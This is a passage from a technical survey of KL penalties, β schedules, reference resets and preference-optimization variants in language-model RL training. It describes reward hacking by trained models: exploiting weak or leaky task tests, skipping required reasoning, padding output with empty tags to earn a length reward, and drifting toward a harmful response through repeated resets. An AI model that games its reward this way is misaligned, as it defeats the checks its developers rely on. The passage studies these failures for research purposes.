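One objection to the penalty is that it leaves a flawed reward uncorrected, as noted in the first section. In the table above, the policy at β = 1 diverges from the reference by 0.30 nats and reaches a gold reward of 0.38. With the correct rewards, the same divergence would yield a gold reward of about 0.67. Another objection is that the penalty restrains both real improvements and the exploitation of reward errors.

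*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* develops this objection into a method. Wang, Liu and Blanchet assume that the true rewards may differ from the learned ones by a limited amount. They minimize the worst-case regret, which is the shortfall from the best policy under the same possible rewards. In practice, this adds a reward bonus that protects responses with high scores and low current probability. Their runs had no explicit KL penalty and reached a peak gold reward of 1.43, compared with 1.27 for GRPO and 1.20 for PPO. A more conventional pessimistic method, which maximizes the worst-case reward, reached only 0.79. These are peak scores, so achieving them in practice requires knowing when to stop training. The researchers still used KL to measure the policy's drift, which they used to set how much reward error to allow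 for.

The counterargument is that limiting the damage is useful when nobody knows where the reward is wrong. The inequality that limits gains to σ√(2K) also limits losses. If the gold reward is roughly normal under the reference, a budget of K nats prevents its average from falling by more than σ√(2K), which is two standard deviations for 2 nats and four for 8 nats.

This protection is weaker against rare, severe failures. Suppose the reference gives a harmful response once in a thousand times. A policy that used its whole budget to make that response more likely could produce it about 4% of the time with 0.1 nats, 22% with 1 nat and 91% with 6 nats. Ziegler and colleagues gave their controller a target of 6 nats for one writing style. Gao and colleagues make the related point that a very small but well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially within a small budget. Even so, a budget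 gives some protection, because a policy without one can produce the harmful response every time.

### Why verifiable rewards weakened the case

In mathematics and programming, a program can often check whether an answer is right. If the check is correct, the proxy and gold rewards are the same on the training problems, so optimizing harder cannot raise the proxy reward while lowering the gold reward on those problems. Lambert says this is why the KL penalty now plays a smaller role.

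With a reward of 0 or 1, the usual penalty strengths also hardly change which policy is best. The optimal policy is the tilted reference, which multiplies the reference's odds of a correct answer by exp(1/β). At β = 0.05, a problem that the reference solves once in a million attempts would have a success rate of 99.8% at the optimum. A penalty this small barely lowers final accuracy if training reaches the optimum. It can still slow learning, and computing it requires running the reference model on every response.

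The small penalty still matters among responses with equal rewards. It favours the reference's proportions among them, as the worked example in the second section showed, while ordinary gradient training without it can gradually put all the probability on one response. With checkable rewards, a penalty is therefore useful more for keeping solutions varied and training stable than for preventing overoptimization.

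Checkers can also be wrong. In *Tmax*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) built 13,565 tasks for training models to work in a computer terminal. A language model they used to audit the tasks classed 76.4% as having tests too weak to enforce a correct solution and 10.9% as leaking the answer. Repairing the tasks raised the trained model's score from 59.8 to 65.6 on one terminal benchmark and from 27.3 to 29.6 on a harder one. They think the repairs left fewer shortcuts for the model to learn.

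*Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports a simpler case, in which a model learned to leave the required reasoning section empty and give only an answer. After the researchers added a reward for length, the model lengthened some responses with extra pairs of empty tags.

### Zero compared with a small constant

In *AGPO*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems at three constant strengths of the reference penalty. The table gives the percentage of problems solved in a single attempt.

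| β | MATH | Olympiad | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GaoKao 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.2 | 38.6 | 30.1 | 11.2 | 61.5 |
| 0.0005 | 76.8 | 38.0 | 29.2 | 10.3 | 60.8 |
| 0.001 | 76.3 | 37.4 | 28.5 | 10.0 | 60.1 |

The differences are small, but the order is the same on all five tests. The penalty did not preserve variety either. The share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, which falls when a model loses some of its ways of solving problems, was never higher with the penalty than without it.

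These results come from a training objective designed to need less regularization. Xu and colleagues penalize wrong answers heavily and reinforce correct ones less when most of the samples for a problem are already correct. This keeps the policy from concentrating on the solutions it already produces most often, which the reference penalty would otherwise help prevent. They also observed that accuracy declined noticeably in runs of hundreds of steps or more at β = 0. A short sweep could therefore select β = 0 even when a longer one would not.

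*Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* reports that training easily collapsed without the penalty and that a β of only 0.0001 prevented this. The authors suggest that the nature of the problems may be responsible. With β this small, the tilted reference puts nearly all its probability on the highest-reward answers, as pure reward maximization would, so the benefit must have come from the penalty's effect during training or on how probability is divided among equally rewarded responses.

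Kaddour (2026), in *Target Policy Optimization*, tested the removal of a KL term that measured distance from the policy that had generated the latest batch, rather than from a fixed starting model. The experiment trained small transformers to reverse a sequence, with a reward only if every token was right. Removing the KL term from GRPO raised the error from 14.5% to 66.6% at length 7 and from 27.6% to 92.5% at length 8, averaged over 20 random seeds. These results are not evidence about reference penalties, because the term acted as a trust region, which matters a good deal when training takes several gradient steps on each batch, as it did here.

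### A falling schedule in ReToolSQL

A falling schedule is a compromise between keeping the penalty and dropping it. The penalty acts early, when the policy is changing fastest, and is gone by the end. Kakkar, Dhir and colleagues (2026), in *RETOOLSQL*, tested such a schedule on models that translate questions into database queries. The model could run draft queries and inspect the data before answering, and the largest part of its reward depended on whether the final query returned the correct result. They trained the small Gemma 4 E4B model in two ways:

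| Training steps | No penalty | Falling schedule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 40 | β = 0 | β = 0.005 |
| 40 to 80 | β = 0 | β = 0.001 |
| 80 onward | β = 0 | β = 0 |

On 1,534 test questions, the falling schedule was 2.09 percentage points (about 32 questions) more accurate than training without a penalty when the model gave its single most likely answer. The gap was 1.96 points when the answer was chosen by a vote over the results of 16 sampled queries. In the main results, which also used the schedule, reinforcement learning raised the small model's accuracy from 65.12% to 68.45%. If that is the same run, training without a penalty gained only about 1.2 points, and the schedule accounts for nearly two thirds of the improvement.

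Kakkar and colleagues attribute the gap to entropy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Without a penalty, entropy fell from about 0.40 to 0.10 in the first 40 steps, and accuracy then stalled. Under the schedule, entropy fell more slowly, to 0.20, and accuracy was still improving after step 100. A policy with very low entropy writes nearly the same query every time, so its samples for a question tend to get the same reward. This leaves GRPO with nothing to learn from, because it learns from reward differences within a group of samples.

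Both runs ended with β = 0, so they had the same final objective. The gap between them is therefore a candidate for a schedule effect as defined in the first section, and a more direct one than most in language-model training. The tied-rewards explanation also fits this task, because many different queries return the same correct result. At β = 0.005, the penalty could hardly have changed the balance between correct and incorrect queries at the optimum, but it could slow the loss of variety among correct ones.

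The experiment does not include a run with a small constant β. The schedule may have helped because the pull came early, or any weak pull might have worked as well, in which case lowering it to zero contributed nothing. The experiment also lacks a run with the penalty only at the end, which would test whether timing matters. The benefit could also come entirely from a slower start, since a penalty restrains early updates, and a lower learning rate might have preserved as much entropy.

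Kakkar and colleagues report no repeated seeds, so the variation between runs with the same settings is unknown. The advantage could also shrink with more training. After step 80 the penalty was gone, and only the reward design and a clipping rule meant to prevent early entropy loss still regularized the policy.

The evidence at 31 billion parameters is weaker. The larger model's entropy started at only 0.17 and fell to between 0.02 and 0.08 during training. Reinforcement learning as a whole raised its accuracy by 1.95 points, compared with 3.33 for the small model. Kakkar and colleagues state that training still went best with the schedule at this size, but they report no accuracy for a 31B run without a penalty, so the 1.95 points cannot be attributed to the schedule. They attribute the smaller gain partly to the low starting entropy and partly to the larger model being stronger at the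 start, which left less room to improve.

Other methods can slow the loss of entropy without a reference penalty. *iGRPO* (Hatamizadeh, Prabhumoye and colleagues, 2026) sets β to zero throughout training. The model first writes several drafts, and the best one becomes part of the prompt for the responses it trains on. With a 7-billion-parameter model, ordinary GRPO lowered entropy from 2.45 to 0.60 in the first tenth of training and to 0.42 by 30%. With drafts, entropy was still 0.80 at 15% of training and 0.48 at 30%. The two runs ended with almost equal entropy, 0.44 and 0.42. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 69.87% with drafts and 68.29% without, for the same number of samples. The drafts also gave the model better material to learn from, so it is hard to say how much the slower decline in entropy contributed to the higher accuracy.

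### Practice in 2026

Several prominent recipes now use β = 0 from the start. According to Lambert, the Chinese model GLM-5 was trained without the penalty "to accelerate RL improvement" (Zeng, Lv and colleagues, *GLM-5*, 2026). That reason fits the calculation above, in which a small penalty slows training more than it lowers final accuracy. Lambert also reports that the recipes for Kimi K2 and K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, have neither a KL penalty nor a reference policy. As an example of a healthy run, he shows a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model trained at β = 0 for about a million episodes. Its reward climbed, while its divergence from the starting model rose and then fluctuated without growing uncontrollably.

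Ivison and colleagues had more trouble training terminal agents without the penalty. Lambert, a co-author, says that they measured the trade-off directly and found that a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and that they chose β = 0 for the final recipe. Their runs often collapsed after 300 steps. To stabilize training, they computed the model's final layer at higher numerical precision, sampled more responses per task and made the test environments more reliable. Reducing noise from the environments could by itself allow a run that would have collapsed at 300 steps to train smoothly to 1,000.

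Such failures come from disagreement between two programs in large training systems and have little to do with distance from the starting model. One program generates the responses and the other computes the updates, and they assign slightly different probabilities to the same text. The generating program may also be running an older copy of the policy. These discrepancies add up over long tasks. Lambert reports that instability in the terminal agents grew once a task took more than 10 model turns and was absent below 5. The Tmax recipe therefore ignores tokens for which the two programs disagree too much, and GLM-5 and Kimi K3 use similar filters. A pull toward the reference may make such a collapse less severe, but it does not remove the disagreement.

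These results don't remove the original reason for a penalty when the reward comes from people's preferences. The gains at β = 0 come from tasks with checkable answers, and training one model on both kinds of task may require a different penalty strength for each. The penalty may also help a model keep abilities it learned earlier, which could otherwise decline unnoticed while the score on the current task rises.

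## Moving the reference during training

Lowering β lets a policy move further from its starting point, and so does moving the reference. A reference reset replaces the reference with a copy of the current policy, which returns the measured divergence to zero. β stays the same, so the policy can then move as far from the new reference as it could from the old one.

### What repeated resets converge to

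Suppose each round of training, from one reset to the next, continues until the policy reaches its optimum. Let π_0 be the original reference, and let ∝ mean "equal after normalization". The first round ends at the tilted reference:

π_1(y) ∝ π_0(y) exp(r(y)/β)

The second round uses π_1 as its reference, so it ends at

π_2(y) ∝ π_1(y) exp(r(y)/β) ∝ π_0(y) exp(2r(y)/β)

After i rounds, the exponent is i r(y)/β, or r(y)/(β/i). The final policy is therefore the optimal policy under a single penalty of strength β/i toward the original reference. Each reset weakens the pull toward the original reference, even though the β in the training settings never changes.

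For the three responses from the first section, with rewards 0, 1 and 2 and β = 1, the rounds end as follows:

| Rounds | A | B | C | KL from latest reference | KL from original | Equivalent single β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 1.06 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.86 | 0.11 | 1.69 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 2.02 | 0.25 |

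The logged divergence from the latest reference would shrink while the policy moved almost as far from the original reference as it could.

The objectives match as well as the optima. Substituting the converged reference π_(i−1) into the objective for round i gives

E[r] − β KL(π ∥ π_(i−1)) = i × ( E[r] − (β/i) KL(π ∥ π_0) ) + constant

The reset run and the β/i run therefore differ only by a factor of i, which Adam largely cancels by rescaling gradients. Any larger difference must come from rounds that stop before the optimum or from training that does not follow the written objective.

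*Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025) extends the formula to rewards that change between rounds. The final policy is the original reference tilted by the sum of all the rewards, divided by β. An early mistake in the reward therefore stays in the reference even after the designer corrects the reward. Suppose the first round overrates response C, with rewards 0, 1 and 2, and the second round uses the correct rewards 0, 1 and 0. C ends with a probability of 0.21 if the reference is reset between the rounds, but 0.07 if the original reference is kept, because the second round's optimum then doesn't depend on the first.

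### A direct test against a falling β

If resets only weaken the original pull, lowering β to β/i in round i should work equally well. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) tested this on summaries of Reddit posts in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained the proxy reward models on about 278,000 pairs of summaries labelled by the gold reward, a reward model with 8 billion parameters. They normally reset the reference every 200 steps.

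The table gives the percentage of summaries that the gold model preferred to the summary in the data set. The fixed and reset runs used the same algorithm, a variant of GRPO.

| Model | Before reinforcement learning | Fixed reference | Resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8 | 62.2 | 78.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6 | 68.5 | 76.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.4 | 54.1 | 70.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28.1 | 82.5 | 82.0 |

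Resets improved three of the four models by 8 to 16 points and barely changed the fourth. The figures have no error bars. With resets, the smaller Pythia model beat the larger one by 1.7 points, so differences of that size may be noise.

Ackermann and colleagues ran the β/i schedule on Pythia 1B, keeping the original reference. It clearly beat a constant β but did not match the resets. They also compared a constant β of 0.06 with resets at β = 0.3. By step 1,200 the reset run had completed six rounds, equivalent to a constant β of 0.05 under the formula. The two runs had similar proxy rewards at that point, but the gold reward was significantly higher with resets.

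Extrapolating from the results of Gao and colleagues, the previous section predicted that two schedules ending at the same divergence would earn the same gold reward. The Pythia result suggests that this does not hold when the reference moves. When Ackermann and colleagues plotted gold reward against divergence from the initial model, no constant β matched the resets.

The advantage mostly disappeared on AlpacaFarm, a data set of general instructions, where the language model GPT-4.1 Nano both provided the preferences and judged the results. These are again win rates in percent:

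| Model | No penalty | Fixed reference | Resets | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 12.8 | 16.9 | 17.4 | 18.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 21.7 | 27.6 | 27.1 | 29.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 44.2 | 52.8 | 49.2 | 59.2 |

For the 1.5B model, they repeated the whole process three times, including the initial fine-tuning and the reward model. The fixed reference scored 25.1, 27.6 and 38.5 (average 30.4), and resets scored 22.3, 27.1 and 42.4 (average 30.6). Resets did better only in the repeat with the most accurate reward model, which is surprising for a method meant to protect against reward errors. The short runs may have disadvantaged resets, since a 500-step run has only two resets at the usual interval, and early stopping could leave fewer.

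### Flat optima as an explanation

Ackermann and colleagues argue that reward hacking, in which a policy exploits errors in its reward, often happens at sharp peaks of the proxy reward. Near such a peak, a small change in the response changes the score a lot, which is unlikely to reflect a real change in quality. The proxy should therefore be more accurate if training ends on a flat peak.

They tracked the size of the gradient while training Pythia 1B with resets. It jumped after each reset as the reward rose quickly, and fell only once the reward had levelled off. Sharpness (the largest loss of reward among 32 random changes to the weights) fell with it, and so did the proxy's error on pairs of summaries from the current policy, as labelled by the gold model. On this account, a long round carries the policy to a flat region where the proxy is accurate, and the reset lets the next round start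 from there. Longer rounds generally gave a better trade-off between gold reward and divergence, as the explanation predicts.

The last column of the AlpacaFarm table gives more direct evidence that flatness matters. Ackermann and colleagues replaced the KL penalty with a penalty on the squared size of the gradient, which gave the best result at all three model sizes. This doesn't establish that resets work by producing flatness. The gradient tends to shrink as any run approaches an optimum, so comparing the gradients of the reset run and the β/i run at the same step would be more informative.

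Their proof assumes continuous actions with normally distributed noise, and a true reward that changes gradually between similar actions. Language models instead choose discrete tokens, and there is no obvious way to measure the distance between two responses. The proof also does not rule out flat regions where the proxy is wrong, and the authors warn that their method could make reward hacking worse there.

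### Other explanations for the gap

The equivalence between resets and β/i assumes that every round converges. The effect of stopping early is easy to calculate for the natural gradient flow from the second section. At every moment the policy is the original reference tilted by exp(s r), where s measures how far training has gone. If the current reference is at s_ref, then

ds/dt = 1 − β (s − s_ref)

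Let β = 1 and let each round last three units of time, which is long enough for the first round to cover 95% of the distance to its optimum. After five rounds, s reaches 4.75 with resets but only 4.07 with the β/i schedule, although both have an optimum at 5. The schedule lags because it approaches each new optimum at a rate of β/i, which falls each round. This lag could explain part of the gap on Pythia, though Adam would shrink it. But both runs pass through the same policies in this flow, so the lag would not raise the gold reward at a given divergence.

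A real network can also leave this path. Its policy at the end of a round may be better or worse than the tilted reference, and a reset carries that difference into the next round. According to Ackermann and colleagues, the schedule did worse because a smaller β still pulls the policy toward the original model, while a reset keeps it near the good region it has just found.

Whether the β/i formula holds also depends on the KL estimator. The formula holds for reverse KL, but Ackermann and colleagues put the TRL library's standard estimator in the loss. If this is the usual GRPO estimator, its gradient resembles that of forward KL, as Shah and colleagues found. For forward KL, the equivalence fails even when every round converges. In the three-response example, two rounds at β = 1 give probabilities of 0.103, 0.151 and 0.746, while one round at β = 0.5 gives 0.145, 0.140 and 0.715. The difference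 is small here, but it means the schedule and the resets may not have had quite the same optimum.

Extra training is less likely to explain the gold-reward comparison, which used the same step for both runs. It could matter more for the win rates, since the authors say resets need many more gradient steps.

Tuning is also hard to rule out as an explanation for the gap. For Pythia 1B, they tried six values of β with a fixed reference and five with resets, so the fixed reference had a fair search over β. But they chose the learning rate for all the models in experiments with Qwen 2.5 1.5B, the model for which resets made no difference to the summaries. Tuning the learning rate for each model might have narrowed the gap on the others.

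### Resets in long reasoning runs

Resets became widely known through ProRL, NVIDIA's project on prolonged reinforcement learning. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes eight consecutive runs that trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. The KL term increasingly dominated the loss, and the policy updates shrank. The researchers therefore reset the reference when validation scores fell or stopped improving.

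Their β was only 0.0001, so it is not obvious how the penalty could dominate. The estimator may explain this. For each sample it equals w − log w − 1, where w is the reference's probability divided by the policy's, so it grows in proportion to w. If the policy samples a token to which the reference assigns 22,000 times more probability, the penalty on that token is about 2.2 after multiplication by β, which is comparable to a large reward signal in GRPO. Resetting the reference returns w to 1 for every token.

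The clearest evidence comes from the first two runs. When the researchers extended the first run without a reset, its score on programming problems dropped sharply. After a reset, the second run continued with the same settings and its validation scores kept improving. But each reset also cleared the optimizer's running averages of past gradients, which may have contributed as much to the recovery as the new reference did. Several later runs also changed the data, the reward, the number of samples or the length limit, so it is even harder to isolate how much the resets helped.

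*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports resets at fixed intervals. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps at β = 0.001, replacing the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps, for 26 rounds. If every round had converged, the strength of the final pull toward the original model would have been about 0.00004. Accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but the resets ran throughout, so the gain does not show how much they contributed. The first reinforcement-learning stage of R1 used the same interval and β.

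A reset can also depend on the measured divergence. In *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to reason in languages such as French, Korean and Thai instead of English. The reference still reasoned mostly in English, so the penalty slowed the change they wanted. They reset the reference whenever the KL loss exceeded 0.2. A controller would have raised β instead, whereas this rule lets the policy diverge by roughly another 0.2 from the new reference.

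### TR-DPO

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of responses without a separate reward model. For each pair, let m be how much larger the difference in log-probability between the preferred response and the other is under the model than under the reference. The loss is −log σ(βm), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)), and the size of its gradient is proportional to σ(−βm). This factor is 0.5 when m = 0 and 0.018 when βm = 4, so a pair that the model already separates well has little further effect.

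DPO often lowers the probability of both responses and shifts probability to text unlike anything in the data. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, suspect that training has trouble reversing this once the loss has flattened. Their method, TR-DPO, moves the reference so that m returns toward zero and the loss regains its curvature. A hard update copies the policy into the reference every τ steps. A soft update blends the two sets of weights after every step:

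reference ← α × policy + (1 − α) × reference

With their usual setting of α = 0.6, the reference follows the policy closely. If the policy moves steadily, the reference is only two thirds of a step behind after each update. This keeps m close to zero, so the gradient factor stays near 0.5 and β acts mainly as a multiplier on the step size. The penalty is written as a pull toward a reference, but it works more like a trust region.

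On AlpacaEval 2, a test of general instructions, the length-adjusted win rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model rose from 18.2% with ordinary DPO to 27.3% with soft updates and 27.7% with hard ones. For an instruction-tuned version, it rose from 40.3% to 43.5% with soft updates and 42.8% with hard ones. The figures for ordinary DPO come from earlier work, so differences in training could account for some of the gain.

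Direct comparisons on Pythia models were less consistent. For summaries with the 6.9-billion-parameter model, soft updates won 40.0% of comparisons against ordinary DPO and lost 47.8%, while hard updates won 49.4% and lost 41.0%. Both lost narrowly at 12 billion parameters.

Gorbatovski and colleagues also varied β and measured how far each model had moved from its starting point. At large divergences, GPT-4 rated the models with a moving reference above ordinary DPO models at the same distance, so they conclude that lowering β is not enough. They leave testing a β that falls during training to future work. Ackermann and colleagues found much weaker effects in their test of TR-DPO, with changes between −1.4 and +1.8 points across four models. They suggest that resets help less in DPO because it has no reward model whose sharp peaks a policy could exploit.

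### References that follow a moving average

A reference can also follow the policy slowly, as an exponential moving average of its weights:

reference ← η × reference + (1 − η) × policy

*EMA Policy Gradient* works out the resulting motion when the gradient changes slowly. Along one direction in weight space, let g be the reward gradient, ℓ the learning rate and F the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the outputs respond to the weights. The distance between policy and reference settles at

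lag = ℓg / (1 − η + ℓβF)

The reference moves by (1 − η) times the lag at each step, and once the lag is constant the policy must move at the same speed:

speed = ℓg (1 − η) / (1 − η + ℓβF)

With a fixed reference, η = 1 and the speed is zero, so the policy stops at a distance of g/(βF) from the reference. With a moving average, the policy keeps moving as long as the reward gradient persists, so the penalty limits its speed but not the total distance it drifts. For example, if η = 0.99 and ℓβF = 0.09, it moves at a tenth of its unpenalized speed. The lag becomes unstable if ℓβF exceeds 1 + η, so a strong penalty requires a small learning rate.

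Zhang and Ba tested this reference on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that answers questions with a search engine. Replacing the fixed reference raised average accuracy over seven data sets from 31.2% to 34.8%. A more precise KL estimator then raised it to about 42%, so most of the improvement came from the estimator. WARP, an earlier method that also has a moving-average reference but applies its KL penalty to whole responses, reached 10.6%. Since a moving reference weakens the original pull, a fixed reference with a smaller or falling β would be a useful comparison.

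They recommend η = 0.99 with an update every 10 steps. An old policy's weight in the average then halves about every 690 steps, so this reference moves far more slowly than one updated with TR-DPO's soft updates.

### Protection against slow drift

A fixed reference limits the total effect of a reward error. Suppose again that the original model gives a harmful response once in a thousand times, and that the reward model scores it 1 point above every alternative. At β = 1, a fixed reference holds the response's probability at 0.27%. With resets, each round multiplies its odds by e, so its probability reaches 0.7% after two rounds, 13% after five and 75% after eight. Each round moves the policy at most 0.13 nats from its latest reference, but the total divergence from the original model reaches 4.6 nats. A limit on KL would not detect this drift unless the KL were measured from the original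 model.

The same weakness applies to changes that the reward neither favours nor opposes, such as the loss of a skill that the current task does not use. A fixed reference pulls the policy back after a random disturbance, but resetting the reference makes whatever remains of the disturbance permanent. A moving-average reference moves partway toward the disturbed policy. In the linear model above, a fraction (1 − η)/(1 − η + ℓβF) of the disturbance then never disappears, which is half when 1 − η equals ℓβF.

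*Manifold-Aware Exploration for Reinforcement Learning in Video Generation* (2026) uses separate penalties to control the policy's speed and position. One measures divergence from the previous policy, and the other measures divergence from an anchor that the training program refreshes periodically because, according to the paper, a fixed anchor can be too restrictive. The policy's total distance from its starting point can still grow, but in larger and less frequent steps. Sun and colleagues, whose two penalties appeared in the section on controllers, measured the second from the base model instead, which preserves a fixed limit.

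Elastic Reset, a 2023 method by Noukhovitch and colleagues, moves the policy back toward its earlier weights instead of moving the reference toward the policy. As Ackermann and colleagues describe it, the method periodically replaces the policy with a moving average of its own weights and restarts the average from the initial model.

In the second reinforcement-learning stage of R1, DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because it found that training on them for longer could lead to reward hacking.

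## Changing the strength within preference optimization

In reinforcement learning, changing β does not change the reward. In direct preference optimization (DPO), β is part of the formula that converts the model's probabilities into a reward, so changing it during training also changes the model of people's preferences that training fits to the data.

### The implied reward

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) starts from the formula in the first section for recovering a reward from its optimal policy, r(y) = β log( π(y)/π_ref(y) ) + β log Z, where β log Z is constant.

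Computing Z would require a sum over every possible response. They avoid this by assuming the Bradley–Terry model, in which people prefer answer w to answer l with probability σ(r(w) − r(l)). Both answers have the same prompt and therefore the same Z, which cancels:

P(w preferred to l) = σ(βm)

Here m is again the difference between the two answers' log-ratios of model to reference, so the DPO loss is the negative logarithm of this probability. The implied reward is β log(π/π_ref). The data determine this reward only up to a constant for each prompt. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, every reward consistent with the Bradley–Terry model has an equivalent of this form.

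### What β controls

Suppose the log-ratio gap m is 5 for one pair. The last column gives the size of the loss gradient with respect to m, β σ(−βm).

| β | Implied reward gap | Preference probability | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.038 |
| 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.78 | 0.056 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.92 | 0.038 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.99 | 0.007 |

The policy is the same in every row, but raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 turns a mild preference into a strong one. In training, the data set the probability, and training adjusts the gap m to match it. If people prefer an answer three times out of four, the best value of βm is ln 3, or about 1.1. The gap must then reach 11 at β = 0.1 but only 2.2 at β = 0.5, so a higher β limits drift from the reference.

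This limit depends on disagreement in the labels. If a pair has only one label, its loss keeps falling as m grows, for any β. A model that can fit every label then has no finite optimum, and how far it moves depends on when training stops.

*Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) writes β as λ/s, where λ is the strength of the KL penalty and s is the amount of noise in people's choices. Preference data alone cannot separate λ from s.

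β also affects the speed of training. Raising it strengthens a pair's gradient while βm is below about 1.28 and weakens the gradient above that point. Kruzhilov trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with plain gradient descent at four values of β. At the smallest, 0.0005, the model hardly moved, although a weak penalty should permit the most drift. The final divergence was largest at β = 0.002, at 0.83 nats per token, and fell to 0.54 at β = 0.01.

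A simple stopping rule explains this pattern. If training on a pair effectively ends once its gradient falls below some tolerance τ, the final gap is

m = (1/β) ln( β/τ − 1 )

This gap is zero at β = 2τ and largest near β = 4.6τ. Below 2τ, training never starts. Adaptive optimizers such as AdamW hide much of the effect by rescaling the gradients, but Kruzhilov found that it returns when β is very small. Annealing β in DPO can therefore act partly as a learning-rate schedule.

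### β-DPO sets the strength by batch

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *β-DPO*, found that the best β depends on the data. When the two answers were close in quality, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the win rate of a 1.4-billion-parameter model from 42% to 33%. When the rejected answer was much worse, a higher β tended to help. Their method therefore raises β for batches whose pairs look easy:

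β_batch = β_0 [ 1 + α (M − M_0) ]

M is the batch's average implied reward gap, computed with β_0, and M_0 is a running average of M. With β_0 = 0.1 and α = 0.6, a batch whose M is 0.5 above M_0 gets β = 0.13. The method also drops 20% of each batch, mostly pairs with unusually large or small gaps.

M_0 lags only about ten batches behind M, so the average β stays close to β_0. The method varies β from batch to batch without raising or lowering it over the long term. Because the batches are random, a pair's β depends partly on which other pairs are in its batch.

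Wu and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic's data set of helpful and harmless dialogues. The table gives the percentage of answers that GPT-4 preferred to the data set's own preferred answer.

| Training | 410M parameters | 1.4B | 2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, constant β | 26.2 | 42.8 | 51.5 |
| Changing β, no filtering | 27.2 | 43.5 | 55.2 |
| β-DPO | 30.2 | 48.7 | 57.1 |

Changing β alone added 1 point or less for the two smaller models and 3.7 for the largest, so much of the full method's gain depends on the filtering. The comparison has no annealed baseline. Using the same rule to set β for each pair did worse than using it for each batch. In a mixture with 40% easy pairs, the win rate was 29.2% with a constant β, 34.9% with a β for each batch and 16.8% with a β for each pair.

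### ε-DPO sets the strength by pair

Lee, Han and colleagues (2025), in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, choose β for each pair by estimating whether a slightly different value would separate the two answers better. Training extra models to find out would be expensive. They approximate those models by combining the next-token scores (logits) f of the current model and the reference:

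β/(1 + ε): (1 + ε) f_model − ε f_ref

β/(1 − ε): (1 − ε) f_model + ε f_ref

If the log-odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one increase steadily as β falls, the pair gets the lower β. If they increase steadily as β rises, the pair gets the higher β. Otherwise, its β stays the same. The average β over the batch becomes the starting β for the next step. With ε = 0.01, β changes by at most about 1% per step, so halving it takes at least about 70 steps.

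For a small ε, this test has a simple form. Let K_w and K_l be the KL divergences from the reference, added up over the tokens of the preferred and rejected answers. Differentiating the log-odds with respect to the mixing weight gives

m − (K_w − K_l)

The method lowers β when this quantity is positive and raises it when it is negative. It therefore tends to weaken the pull on pairs the model has already learned and strengthen it on pairs the model still gets wrong. A long preferred answer also makes a higher β more likely, because it accumulates more divergence.

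β-DPO tends to do the opposite, raising β when the gap is large. Lee and colleagues confirmed the contrast by measuring the average gaps of the pairs for which ε-DPO would raise or lower β. They argue that a higher β helps with confusing pairs because it strengthens their gradients. This agrees with the calculation above, since βm is small for such pairs.

On AlpacaEval 2, an 8-billion-parameter instruction-tuned Llama 3 model had a length-adjusted win rate of 40.3% with DPO, 43.4% with β-DPO and 46.4% with ε-DPO. Without the length adjustment, ε-DPO scored 44.9%, below TR-DPO's 46.8% and 47.2%. The figures for the other methods come from earlier papers, and the comparison again has no annealed baseline.

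### DualLoop-DPO combines two kinds of feedback

Chai (2026), in *Adaptive KL Control for Direct Preference Optimization in Instruction-Following LLMs*, uses a fast loop that raises β on batches where the model is uncertain, as measured by an entropy H:

β = β_base (1 + 4H)

A slow loop adjusts β_base to hold a running average of the divergence near 0.04:

β_base ← β_base exp( 0.01 (KL − 0.04)/0.04 )

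The slow loop works much like the controller of Ziegler and colleagues. It leaves β_base unchanged when the divergence is within 10% of the target, and it keeps β_base between 0.05 and 2. If the divergence is twice the target, β_base grows by 1% per step.

Chai justifies the method by arguing that a high β amplifies updates and causes drift. But the slow loop raises β when the model has moved too far, which would make drift worse if that were the main effect. Raising β does reduce drift once training approaches an optimum with a finite gap, but early in training it can make the model move faster unless the optimizer rescales the gradients. Chai's runs lasted only 120 steps.

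The runs trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 300 pairs with one random seed. The figures below combine the judgments of two language models.

| Opponent | DualLoop-DPO win rate |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 87.0% |
| Constant β | 86.3% |
| Annealed β | 86.0% |
| β-DPO | 77.6% |
| ε-DPO | 77.5% |

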